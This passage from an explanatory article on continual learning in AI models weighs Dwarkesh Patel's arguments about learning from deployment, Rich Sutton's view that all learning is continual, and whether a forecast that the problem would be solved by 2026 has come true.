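In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Patel compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone through a series of students who have never played. Each student tries once, fails, and writes down what went wrong for the next. The tenth student would have excellent notes but no practice. The comparison is a little unfair because language models practise many skills in training before they read any notes. It fits best when a job needs a skill that training did not cover.

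In his June essay, Patel argues that there are many such jobs. Reinforcement learning works well when software can check the result and the developer can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Programming meets both conditions. Online shopping meets only the first, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents testing its checkout. Winning a court case or building a company meets neither very well, since the result may take years and nobody can replay the events. Patel thinks the most useful information for this kind of work appears only after deployment, and that developers throw it away. He estimates that serving takes 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute without helping improve the model.

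That estimate may be high for Anthropic. Serving paying customers accounted for about 27% of its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, though that figure excludes free users.

Patel also doubts that skills learned in short exercises carry over to long projects. He cites Amodei's explanation that models can get worse in long conversations because developers may train them on shorter contexts than they serve. Patel reasons that if training on short contexts does not prepare a model for long ones, training on office tasks may not prepare it to run a business for a year. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

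Patel argues convincingly that deployment data is valuable, but using it does not require a new kind of learning. A developer can collect feedback, with permission, and use it to train the next release. His examples are also the least useful for such training. A court case gives one result after a year of decisions, and current methods need thousands of results. To learn from a single case as a lawyer does, a model would need a far more efficient learning method, whether its weights were updated every hour or every six months.

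He does not expect this soon. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, a December 2025 essay, he put human-level AI a decade or two away. He expects it to have a large effect, because billions of copies could combine what each had learned.

### Learning as the normal state

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the industry is wrong to treat continual learning as a special case. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that only recently has anyone needed a special name for it. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

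Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever a model has learned is therefore an approximation, and the model has to keep adjusting it as it proves wrong. On this view, a larger training run only delays when a frozen model becomes out of date. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which would count against Google's rehearsal stage, because a model that trains on its own writing gets no new evidence about the world. Google's method does start from material the model has recently read, so the objection applies more to the rehearsal than to the facts being rehearsed.

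Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he and colleagues published in 2024. It regularly resets a small share of a network's least-used units to random values, and the experiments showed that this keeps a network able to learn new tasks. His claim about forgetting goes further than those experiments, because keeping old abilities is a separate problem and the networks were tiny compared with a frontier model. Oak Lab's stated goal is a system with a trillion weights that learns constantly on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

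### The forecast for 2026

As of 4 December, Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left. Whether it has come true depends on what counts as "solved", which he did not define.

| Possible meaning | Closest example by early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that carries lessons from one session to the next | Claude's notes, with dreaming to correct them | Partly |
| A model that trains on live use and reaches every user | Cursor's Composer, for programming only | In one field |
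| A general model whose weights keep learning each user's job without losing old skills | None publicly known | No |

If continual learning means lasting changes to the weights, the forecast has failed for general models unless a lab releases something unexpected this month. Someone who counts notes as continual learning could call the forecast nearly right, but Anthropic separates Claude's memory from fine-tuning, and A1.ro points out that dreaming leaves the model's basic abilities unchanged.

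Outsiders can't rule out that a laboratory has a working method it has chosen not to release, especially in a year when safety concerns led both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back. Such a method would support Amodei's claim about difficulty more than Douglas's claim about the year.

Search Engine Journal's columnist says he will treat the sleep method purely as research if no Google model announcement in the next 18 months or so mentions periodic updates between releases, learning in production or anything like a consolidation cycle. He also says that if one sleep cycle costs about as much as a training run, frequent updates will make no economic sense even if the method works.
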